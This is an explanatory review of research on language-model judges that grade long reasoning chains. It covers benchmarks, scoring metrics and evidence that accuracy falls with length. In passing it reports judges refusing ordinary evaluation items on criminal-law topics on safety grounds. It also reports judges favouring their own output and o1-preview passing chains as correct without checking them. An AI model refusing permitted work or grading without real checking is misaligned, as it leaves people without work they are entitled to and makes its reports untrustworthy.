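# Using language models to grade long reasoning chains: how reliability changes with length, and what filtering a dataset by length does

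## What a judge is asked to do with a reasoning chain

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a step-by-step argument, called a reasoning chain, before giving its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and most leading models now work this way. The model that wrote a chain is its generator. Researchers measure a chain's length in tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one.

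Researchers study these chains to learn where an argument goes wrong, how often the generator backtracks, or how soon it reaches its answer. Often a second language model, called the judge, reads each chain and labels it following a set of instructions. Those labels go into benchmark scores, training data and published claims about how models reason, and any errors in them carry over. There is evidence that some judges make more errors as chains get longer.

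People can label the errors in reasoning chains, but this is expensive. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains in which people marked the errors. Each chain went to three annotators with master's degrees or doctorates, then to two reviewers. The labelling cost about $15 per chain on average, or some $18,500 for the whole set.

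### How long the chains are

How much a judge has to read depends heavily on the problems. The averages below come from *ConCISE* (Qiao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which develops a method for shortening chains. The generator is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

| Problem set | Average tokens per response | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
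| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,442 | 41 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 3,854 | 114 |
| AIME 2024 (a harder competition, 30 problems) | 13,574 | 463 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the same model averages 8,142 tokens. The runs were capped at 32,000 tokens on AIME and 16,000 elsewhere, so the averages would be somewhat higher without the cap. Steps are roughly 30 tokens long throughout, and harder problems produce more of them. For AIME, Qiao and colleagues sampled eight chains per problem. That makes 240 chains and more than three million tokens for one version of one model, and their comparison covers fourteen versions.

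Published averages for 2026 models are several times larger than the AIME figure, partly because the problems are harder. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave leading models 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, at the highest effort settings. Average output ran from 22,200 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80,300 for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.6 Sol Max at 37,100, Kimi K3 at 48,400 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 61,800. The tasks differ, so these averages aren't directly comparable with the AIME figure, but they show how much a judge may now have to read.

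Some chains are also far longer than the average. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, bought answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2026 from several commercial models. The questions are short, so the cost of a call depends mostly on the length of the output. For Claude Fable 5, the median call cost about 10 cents and the most expensive almost $2, nineteen times as much. On five of the problems, GPT-5.4-mini cost four times as much per call at high effort as at low effort. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on more efficient reasoning, reports that 13% of ordinary runs on AIME 2025 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 0.3% on GPQA-Diamond, where the limit was 24,576. A chain that reaches the limit stops mid-argument and may contain no final answer for a judge to find.

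### Judging the final answer

When a judge has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer, it reads two short expressions and decides whether they are equivalent. It doesn't need to read the chain, so the chain's length hardly matters. A judge is often unnecessary. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a simple program can compare.

A judge becomes useful when one answer can take many forms. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on questions drawn from recent mathematics papers. MathArena originally used a symbolic parser, a program that checks whether two formulas are mathematically equal, but the parser needed more manual intervention as the problems got harder. MathArena switched to a judge in August 2026, and the judge agreed with the true label on 99.65% of the responses from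 all earlier editions.

The reference answer can be wrong. *DoubtLess* corrects an answer key in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The question asked for the sum of the digits of (10³ + 1)², which is 4, but the key gave (10³ + 1)² itself. A judge that followed the key would have marked every correct response wrong.

Grading is much harder without a reference answer. The judge must solve the problem itself or follow the argument closely enough to see whether it holds, so its own mathematical ability limits how well it can grade. For proofs, where there may be no short answer to compare, Dekoninck and colleagues warn that judges show systematic biases, including a preference for their own output. Some researchers give the judge more than a reference answer. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4 Pro Preview as a judge in two ways. On one benchmark, the judge only decides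 whether a response matches the reference answer, which doesn't require reading the whole derivation. On another, with 40 problems that call for detailed derivations, it must read the whole derivation to score each response from 0 to 100 against a reference solution and a marking scheme written for that problem.

Sometimes the task can be redesigned so that the judge does no mathematics. In BrokenArXiv, a MathArena benchmark, models are asked to prove a claim that a recent paper has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the response claims a proof, alters the statement, admits a limitation or rejects the claim. Unsolved problems have no known answers to grade against, so Wang and colleagues choose ones whose solutions a program can test, for instance by comparing a proposed formula with a numerical value to as many as 20 digits.

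### Finding the faulty part

To locate an error, a judge has to read the chain itself, because a correct final answer can rest on a bad step and a wrong answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Someone must first decide how to divide the chain into units. He et al. split each chain into steps at its blank lines, then had GPT-4 group consecutive steps into sections, each covering one sub-task such as analysing the problem or verifying a calculation. The chains average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, so a typical section is under 300 tokens. The chain with the most sections has 53.

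People then labelled each section for whether it tried a new strategy, whether it helped towards the right answer, whether it contained an error, and whether it contained a reflection, meaning steps in which the generator rechecks or doubts an earlier conclusion. For each error, they also recorded the step where it began, an explanation and a correction. A language model had divided the chains into sections, so the human labels depend partly on where the model placed the boundaries between sub-tasks.

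A judge tested on DeltaBench receives the question and the entire reasoning chain and must list every faulty section. He et al. also tested process reward models, which are trained to score each step or section in turn. Because these models produce scores rather than a list of faulty sections, the researchers counted a section as faulty if its score fell more than one standard deviation below the dataset average.

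### Labelling structure

Other studies have the judge label what each part of the chain does instead of grading its correctness. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o divide chains into six behaviours: restating the task, deduction, recalling facts, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. A single sentence could receive more than one label. The judge had to return the chain's text with the labels inserted, so its output was about as long as its input, which was manageable because the researchers capped responses at 1,000 tokens. Even so, they acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour and sometimes marked one that was absent.

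Wang and colleagues also use six categories, but theirs are different and include planning, verification and exploration. Counts of "backtracking" may therefore not match across studies. They could label chains only from open-weight models, because the chains of the commercial models in their comparison are hidden. When a chain is hidden, a judge can check only the final answer.

Qiao and colleagues ask their judge, Qwen-Max, for less output but more interpretation. It returns the numbers of the steps that belong to reflections, grouped by episode, and the number of the first answer step, which is the earliest step where the chain reaches its final answer. They include a short example about which day of the week falls 40 days from Tuesday.

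| Step | What the chain does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the question | |
| 2 | Recalls that weekdays repeat every 7 days | |
| 3 | Divides 40 by 7 and gets 5 weeks and 5 days | |
| 4 | Rechecks: 7 × 5 = 35, and 40 − 35 = 5 | Reflection |
| 5 | Notes that day 35 is a Tuesday, leaving 5 days | |
| 6 | Counts forward from Tuesday to Sunday | First answer step |
| 7 | Concludes that the answer is Sunday, then goes over the count again | Reflection |
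| 8 | States the final answer, Sunday | |

To find the first answer step, the judge has to take the final answer from the end of the chain and find the step where it first appears. This takes some judgment here, because step 6 says only that five days after Tuesday is Sunday, and the full statement about 40 days comes in step 7. A stricter reader could choose step 7, and the chain would then have no reflections after its first answer step. Under the printed labels it has one. Qiao and colleagues use the number of reflections after the first answer step to compare methods.

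The wording of the prompt can add to the difficulty. This prompt defines the first answer step in terms of the chain's own final answer, but the judge must then output the "first correct step". For the weekday chain, both phrases refer to the same step. If the final answer is wrong, no step is correct in the ordinary sense, and a judge could reasonably follow either phrase.

For some purposes, Qiao and colleagues replace the judge with a simple word search, which takes less compute. It flags any step that contains one of 13 signals such as "wait", "alternatively" or "verify". On the weekday chain it would flag steps 4 and 7, as the judge does. The judge's prompt includes another example, a nine-step chain on 2 + 3, in which six steps belong to reflections. The word search would find only four of them, because the other two continue a recheck that an earlier step began and contain no signal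 word. Qiao and colleagues therefore use the judge when they need every step of a reflection, but they limit the length of the chains it labels.

### Scoring the judge

To say how good a judge is, researchers compare its labels with labels they trust, usually from people. Suppose a chain has 16 sections and people have found 3 of them faulty. The judge flags 4 sections, and 2 of those are truly faulty. Precision is the share of flagged sections that are faulty, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of faulty sections that the judge flagged, here 2/3 = 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

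F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.57

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays near the lower of the two, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything. If it flagged all 16 sections, recall would be perfect, but precision would drop to 0.19 and F1 to 0.32.

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of sound sections that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. The judge wrongly flagged 2 of the 13 sound sections, so specificity is 11/13 = 0.85.

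Agreement is the share of all sections on which the judge and the people give the same label. Here it is 13 out of 16, or 0.81, which looks respectable until one notices that a judge that never flagged anything would also agree on 13 out of 16. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

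People call 3/16 of the sections faulty and the judge flags 4/16. If their labels were independent, both would label a section faulty with probability 3/16 × 4/16 and sound with probability 13/16 × 12/16, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.66. Kappa is therefore 0.45 for this judge, and it is 0 for the judge that flags nothing. Kappa also works with more than two labels, such as the six behaviours in Venhoff and colleagues. It can also be computed between two human annotators, where a low value suggests that the label itself is poorly defined.

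Precision and F1 depend on how common faults are, which matters when comparing chains of different lengths. If the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, graded a chain of 53 sections with 3 faulty ones, it would still find 2 of the 3 on average, but it would also flag nearly 8 of the 50 sound sections. Precision would fall to 0.21 and F1 to 0.32, even though the judge was no worse at assessing a section.

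A judge's measured performance also depends on what researchers ask it to find. In He and colleagues' tests, the best judge, GPT-4-turbo-128k, identified the first error in 57% of chains and at least one error in 69%, but its F1 for finding all the faulty sections was only 40.8 out of 100. Its overall precision was 37.4 and its recall 57.2, which have a harmonic mean of 45.2. The published F1 is lower because He and colleagues calculate F1 for each chain and then average the results, so a chain in which the judge finds none of the faulty sections scores zero.

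## What has been measured about length and judge accuracy

Two benchmarks, DeltaBench and LongJudgeBench, compare judges' performance on short and long reasoning chains, and in both, judges did worse on the longer ones. Neither comparison separates length from other things that change with it, such as the number of errors in a chain or the difficulty of the problem. LongJudgeBench also covers other kinds of long text, and judges showed no decline on some of them as length increased.

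### The decline on DeltaBench

Three early reasoning models wrote the chains in DeltaBench: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The chains cover mathematics (562), programming (373), physics, chemistry and biology (154), and general reasoning (147), and they range from 180 to 13,246 tokens. Before human labelling, He and colleagues used automatic checks to select chains whose final answers were probably wrong, so that annotators would spend their time on chains with errors. The judges therefore read mostly failed chains, and their scores may not apply to a dataset that keeps only chains with correct answers.

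The scores below are for finding all the faulty sections of a chain, in percent. The two models marked PRM are process reward models.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
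| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |

Reasoning models had no advantage as judges. The small models distilled from R1 often answered the question instead of criticising the chain, and o1-preview tended to assume a chain was correct without checking it. R1 scored 36% lower when judging its own chains than when judging those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 36 on calculation errors but 23 on strategy errors.

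The gap between judges and process reward models depends partly on the method for turning reward scores into labels. With a different threshold, the best process reward model reached an F1 of 46.5, higher than any judge. He et al. consider this an overestimate, because the threshold forces the model to label a fixed share of the material as faulty. On a measure that needs no threshold, the section to which the same model gave its lowest score was actually faulty in 49% of chains.

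He and colleagues compared F1 across chains of different lengths. Judges such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did fairly well on chains of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but every judge did markedly worse at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens. Process reward models had a lower average score, but it stayed roughly level as chains got longer. The paper shows these results in a chart and doesn't state the size of the drop, so readers can't use it to derive a correction factor for their own data. Qiao and colleagues, whose judge marked reflections rather than errors, also report a decline above about 5,000 tokens.

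### Whether short and long chains are comparable

F1 depends on the share of sections that are faulty, which may change with length. He et al. don't report the number of sections or errors at each length.

Sections in DeltaBench average about 280 tokens, so a 2,000-token chain has about 7 sections and a 6,000-token one has about 21. The judge in the earlier worked example catches two thirds of faulty sections and wrongly flags 2 in every 13 sound ones.

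| Chain | Faulty sections | Expected correct flags | Expected false flags | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 sections | 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 21 sections | 2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 21 sections | 6 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

If the longer chain has the same number of errors as the short one, F1 falls by a third even though the judge hasn't changed. If errors grow in proportion to length, F1 stays the same. A decline like the one on DeltaBench could therefore come from the judge, from the mix of correct and incorrect sections, or from both.

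He et al. also scored process reward models on the same chains with the same measure, so sparser errors in longer chains should have lowered their F1 too. Their F1 stayed level, which suggests that the judges did get worse at assessing sections in longer chains. This evidence is weak, because the process reward models had low scores to begin with and may have gained on long chains for some unrelated reason.

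### Evidence from agent records

The effect of the mix is easier to see in records of agents, which are language models that use tools such as search engines to complete a task. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 such records with 8,509 steps. Two human experts labelled every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and agreed on 89.1% of steps (a kappa of 0.77). The experts could see labels suggested by three language models but don't seem to have copied them, since their final labels matched each model's on only 67% to 72% of steps.

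In much of this data, failed records tend to be longer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, successful records average 2.7 steps and failed ones 5.2. In the successful records 14% of steps are incorrect, compared with 65% in the failed ones. Fan and colleagues also found that judges tend to call steps correct. A judge that labeled 90% of the acceptable steps correctly but only 50% of the incorrect ones would score 84% on the successful records and 64% on the failed ones. Because the failed records are longer, sorting by length would make much of that gap look like an effect of length.

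The first error can also come later in a longer chain, and this alone makes it harder to find, because a judge must pass every sound step before it and then catch the faulty one. If steps are independent, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.75 finds an error at step 4 with probability 0.95³ × 0.75 = 0.64, and an error at step 12 with probability 0.95¹¹ × 0.75 = 0.43. Any measure that requires a run of correct judgments will fall with length in this way, including accuracy at locating the first answer step if the judge works through the chain in order.

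Dividing a benchmark into easy and hard items doesn't isolate length either. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built TELBench, a set of 1,000 agent records in which experts verified the faulty parts. Its 400 hard records are typically longer than the 600 easy ones, but they also contain subtler errors and more harmless exploration that a judge could mistake for an error. Any of these differences could lower a judge's score on the hard records.

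### Other kinds of long text

LongJudgeBench tests whether the decline holds more widely. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, built it because earlier tests of judges used short texts, typically a few hundred tokens. It combines six datasets with human judgments, and the texts average 9,250 tokens. Depending on the dataset, the judge scores a single text, chooses between two, or ranks several. Chen and colleagues convert scores and rankings into preferences between pairs of texts, then measure accuracy as the share of the judge's preferences that match the human ones.

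The dataset closest to this topic is a sample of 316 responses from the hard part of VerifyBench, which consists of cases where strong models disagreed. Each response contains a model's reasoning and a final answer, and the judge must decide whether the answer is correct. At least two people labelled each response.

For the length analysis, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 as judges. They gave the judges no reference answers or marking criteria, although a reference answer helps considerably on VerifyBench. They sorted each dataset by length, divided it into four equal-sized groups and computed the judges' accuracy on each.

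| Dataset | Text | Median tokens | Accuracy from shortest to longest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | Reasoning with a final answer | 1,693 | Falls |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Creative writing | 2,179 | No decline, and some judges improve |
| MA | Medical systematic reviews | 4,516 | No consistent pattern |
| DeepResearch Bench | Research reports in Chinese | 9,605 | Highest in the second group |
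| RealDeepResearch | Research reports in Chinese and English | 9,610 | Falls |
| SurGE | Surveys of scientific literature | 35,949 | Falls |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship between length and judge accuracy is "dataset-specific and cannot be simply summarized as *longer ...". The datasets' median lengths support this conclusion. Accuracy falls as length increases on both the dataset with the shortest texts and the one with the longest, while the two sets of research reports show different patterns despite having almost the same median length. A token limit that suits one task may therefore be wrong for another.

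For reasoning chains, the result agrees with DeltaBench's and comes from much newer judges. It also uses a simpler label, one verdict per response, so the number of sections can't distort the score as it does F1. But the share of wrong answers may still differ between the groups, and longer responses probably come from harder problems.

The evidence has other limits. Each of the four VerifyBench groups has only 79 responses. At an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, enough to hide or exaggerate a moderate decline. The four judges show similar trends, but they all read the same responses, so these aren't four independent tests. Their accuracy over the whole sample was only 53% to 62%, which leaves little room to fall before reaching the level of a coin toss. GPT-5.2 reached 71% under the same conditions, but the length analysis doesn't include it.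 The median response has under 1,700 tokens, so the two shorter groups lie below that length, and much of the comparison concerns chains that a typical length filter would keep.

Much of the decline on SurGE may come from which texts are paired. Each topic has four surveys: one written by people, averaging 23,419 tokens, two from elaborate automated systems, averaging 42,429 and 47,028, and one from a simple baseline system, averaging 2,156. Chen and colleagues define a pair's length as the average of its two texts. By these averages, the shortest pairs would mostly compare the human survey with the baseline's, and the longest would compare the two elaborate systems. The first comparison is presumably much easier, regardless of length.

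Missing judgments could also explain some of the decline. Chen and colleagues count an item as wrong if the judge returns no verdict, either because the input exceeds the model's limit or the model refuses on safety grounds. Longer texts are more likely to exceed the limit, and the longest report in DeepResearch Bench has about 158,000 tokens. The refusals occur mainly in RealDeepResearch, on questions about criminal law. Researchers who repeat this kind of analysis should report missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.

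Creative writing is the one case where longer texts seem easier for some judges, and that result is fragile too. Judges saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on 62% of pairs by choosing the same position both times, as did Qwen3-Max on 43% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. Each such pair counts as half right regardless of length, so only the other 38% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pairs can show any trend. Judging creative writing is also a matter of taste, so it is a poor guide to how well judges find errors in mathematics.

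### Newer judges on harder material

The judges in DeltaBench's comparison date from early 2025 or before. Better judges now exist, and the clearest evidence for step-by-step grading comes from mathematical proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 recent olympiad and university competition problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps in total. The models wrote these proofs out for a grader, so the proofs are tidier than the reasoning chains behind them.

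Fifty-two annotators, 35 of whom had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled every step. Each solution went through one round of labelling and three of review. The first round took 90 minutes per solution on average, and up to four hours for the longest solution. The annotators marked a step as incorrect if it contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification, or relied on an earlier error. Under that rule, one early mistake can cause most steps in a long proof to be marked incorrect. The annotators marked 780 steps as incorrect.

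Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive label. The table below converts their figures so that sensitivity again refers to faulty steps.

| Model | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 88.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7 | 94.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 22.1 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 98.2 |

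The weaker judges accept almost everything. GPT-4.1 accepts 98% of sound steps, but it also accepts six of every seven faulty ones. A judge like this would greatly undercount the errors in a set of chains.

Finding the first error was harder than labelling steps. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 directly for the first error, it found the error in 63% of the faulty solutions and correctly reported no error in 79% of the sound ones. Several strong judges did better when they labelled every step and the researchers took the first step marked incorrect as the first error.

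Pandit and colleagues break their results down by judge, task and generator rather than by length. Their main score, which they call balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity. It would suit a length comparison well because, unlike ordinary F1, it doesn't depend on how common faulty steps are, so the change in mix described above would not affect it.

*Hard2Verify* also shows how large an effect difficulty can have. When asked to find the first error in a solution, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older set of mathematical solutions, and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The solutions in ProcessBench average 7.6 steps, according to a comparison by Wang, Feng and colleagues, and those in *Hard2Verify* average 9.3. Individual steps may be longer in olympiad proofs, but about two extra steps are unlikely to explain a fall of that size. Harder mathematics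 is a more plausible reason. Since harder problems also produce longer chains, a study that sorts chains by length without holding difficulty fixed will partly measure the effect of difficulty.

Extra reasoning by the judge has mixed effects. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. But on LongJudgeBench, turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered its average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. Changing a judge's reasoning setting can therefore affect its results as much as changing the model, so any report of a length effect should state the setting.

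Other recent benchmarks use long material without isolating the effect of length. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 100,000 annotated items from medicine, law and academic peer review. The labels record violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, fairness, grounding in the source material, helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges struggle to identify subtle reasoning errors in long contexts, and they train their own judge to do better. The finding about leading judges concerns long contexts as a whole, so it doesn't show at what length accuracy begins to fall or how fast.

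Zhao and colleagues also warn that human annotators may miss subtle flaws in lengthy reasoning. This affects every comparison here that uses human labels. If annotators overlook more errors in long chains, a judge's correct detections of those errors will count as false positives, and its measured precision will fall with length even though its labels are right.

One way around this is to plant the errors, so that their positions are known in advance. *ReasoningLens* (2026) introduces LensBench, a set of long chains into which GPT-5.4 inserts mistakes of chosen types. Researchers could use the same approach to put an identical error in a short chain and a long one. But GPT-5.4 also had to remove chains that already contained errors. If it misses more of those errors in long chains, the parts of the benchmark assumed to be correct will contain more mistakes as length increases.

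Judges can also be very reliable when the label is simple. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge reads a chain and decides whether the model mainly tried to solve the problem or mainly concluded that it was unsolvable. Two people labelled 100 of the chains. The judge's kappa with each of them was 0.94, and their kappa with each other was 0.96. A judge can make this decision from the general course of a chain, but it can miss an error by overlooking a single line. High agreement on a label for the whole chain is therefore not evidence that the same judge can locate a faulty step.

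### Chains above 10,000 tokens

There is least evidence about the lengths that now matter most. DeltaBench's longest chain has 13,246 tokens, and the decline that He and colleagues describe begins well below that. Most VerifyBench responses are far shorter. On research mathematics, the leading models discussed earlier produce outputs that are longer on average than DeltaBench's longest chain. LongJudgeBench includes much longer texts, but they are reports and surveys, and the judge compares their overall quality instead of looking for a faulty step.

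On long chains, a judge may fail to return labels at all. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026), a paper on models that translate problems into formal languages, uses a judge to label every paragraph of chains that average 26,572 tokens for DeepSeek. In a pilot with 6,000-token segments, the judge repeated itself until it ran out of output space in 83% of responses. With 2,000-token segments, this happened in 7%. The comparison uses an early version of one prompt and measures completion rather than accuracy. A researcher who drops the failed responses may lose labels mostly from the longest inputs.

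### The studies compared

In the table, "none reported" means that the main results don't compare shorter and longer items.

| Study | Judge models | Label | Length | Direction as length increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, judges | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and others | All faulty sections | 180–13,246 tokens | F1 falls, clearly so by 4,000–7,000 |
| He and colleagues, process reward models | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and others | All faulty sections | 180–13,246 tokens | Roughly level, at a lower score |
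| Chen and colleagues, reasoning | Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6 | Whether the final answer is correct | Median 1,693 tokens | Accuracy falls |
| Chen and colleagues, other texts | The same four | Quality or preference | Medians of 2,179–35,949 tokens | Falls on two datasets, no steady decline on three |
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 27 others | Every step of a proof, and the first error | 9.3 steps on average | None reported |
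| Zhao and colleagues | Leading models of 2026 | Violations of six principles | Long contexts | None reported |
| *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* | One judge, in a pilot | Every paragraph | Segments of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens | Far more failures to finish |

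## Why long chains are harder to judge

A long reasoning chain gives the judge more sections to get wrong, more text to keep track of, and more labels to write. It also usually comes from a harder problem, and it may make a wrong answer look more convincing. Any of these could explain why judges do worse on long chains, and several may act together. They call for different remedies. For example, splitting a chain into pieces may help a judge that loses track of long texts, but not one that can't solve the problem.

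### More chances to err

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound sections and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it flags none of n sound sections is 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this probability for 16 sections, the average for a DeltaBench chain, and for 53, the maximum.

| Sound sections wrongly flagged | No false alarm in 16 sections | No false alarm in 53 sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% | 59% |
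| 2% | 72% | 34% |
| 5% | 44% | 7% |

The judge assesses individual sections equally well in short and long chains. But even if it wrongly flags only 1% of correct sections, a researcher who used its flags to count chains with at least one error would include 15% of flawless 16-section chains and 41% of flawless 53-section chains. Longer chains would therefore appear to contain more errors.

Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, observed this kind of compounding on synthetic logic proofs of adjustable length. As the proofs grew from one deduction to five, the accuracy of individual step labels stayed nearly constant, but the share of proofs with every label right fell. These proofs are much shorter than a typical reasoning chain, and the labelling method uses the correct final answer, which a judge often doesn't have.

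A judge's mistakes are rarely independent. A judge that misreads the problem may object to everything that follows from the correct reading, so its false alarms cluster in a few chains. Suppose it misreads 2% of problems, flags half the sections in those chains and makes no false alarms elsewhere. It still flags 1% of sound sections overall, but 98% of chains have no false alarms, whether they have 16 sections or 53. Mistakes can also cluster when a chain repeats a calculation, because a judge that gets it wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

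An early error in a chain can also cause later ones. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes what happens when a checker works forward, testing whether each block follows from the problem and the blocks it has already accepted. A faulty block can look plausible at that point, and only its consequences look wrong, so the first block the checker rejects may come well after the original error.

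When an error leads to later errors, it can be easier to notice that something is wrong but harder to locate the original error. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of catching the original error and an independent 60% chance of catching each of three later consequences. It will notice something wrong 97% of the time but catch the original error only 60% of the time. A longer chain may contain more such consequences, so length could improve a judge's score for detecting errors while lowering its score for locating them.

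Compounding alone does not change the rate of mistakes per section. If a judge flags 1% of sound sections in short chains and 3% in long ones, something besides compounding must be raising the rate.

### Weaker use of long inputs

Language models can also get worse at a task just because the input is longer. The best way to test this is to keep the task the same and add irrelevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. They also asked the models to recite the problem word for word, to check that the models could still find it.

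Du and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice problems with 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays added as filler. The model could recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than without the filler. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space. In the strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the problem and the question, which left the distance between the two as the only change. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

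| Model | Filler | Accuracy without filler (%) | Change at 7,500 tokens (points) | At 15,000 | At 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | 86.1 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | 64.5 | −4.8 | −8.2 | −15.1 |
| GPT-4o | Blank space | 87.8 | −7.0 | −8.5 | −7.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Blank space | 83.2 | +7.7 | +8.6 | +6.2 |

Length alone harms some models, though the effect varies a lot by model and task. With 7,500 tokens of blank space added, GPT-4o, one of the judges whose scores fell on DeltaBench, lost 7 points on GSM8K, 2 on the multiple-choice questions and none on a coding test. These tasks are easier than judging because everything the model needs is in one place. A judge may have to compare a claim near the end of a chain with a definition thousands of tokens earlier.

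Those tasks did not involve judging, but *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on long inputs. Each judge read a question, a source text of up to 128,000 tokens and two answers, then chose the better answer and explained why. Most of the four models did well when the source text was under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one of the two tasks. A score so far below chance suggests that many of the verdicts were missing or unusable.

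Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) uses it to compare ordinary judges with decision models such as Jev 1.14, which return a probability for each option without writing any text.

| Judge, accuracy (%) | 4K tokens (59 items) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
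| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 |

GPT-5.6 shows little decline up to 32,000 tokens, while Haiku and Jev do worse at the longest length shown. The longest group has only 41 items, so the margin of error is at least 12 points either way. The items also differ between groups, so neither this comparison nor Tang and colleagues' holds the task fixed. In both, most of the length comes from the source text rather than the answers being judged.

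In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same for judges while varying answer length, but they used short answers. They wrote pairs of answers a few sentences long, one sound and one with a planted error, then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length without changing its meaning. A judge passed only if it preferred the sound answer both before and after the padding. In a separate test, they rewrote the answers in a more formal style at nearly the same length.

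| Judge | Right before and after restyling (%) | Right before and after padding (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9 | 10.6 |

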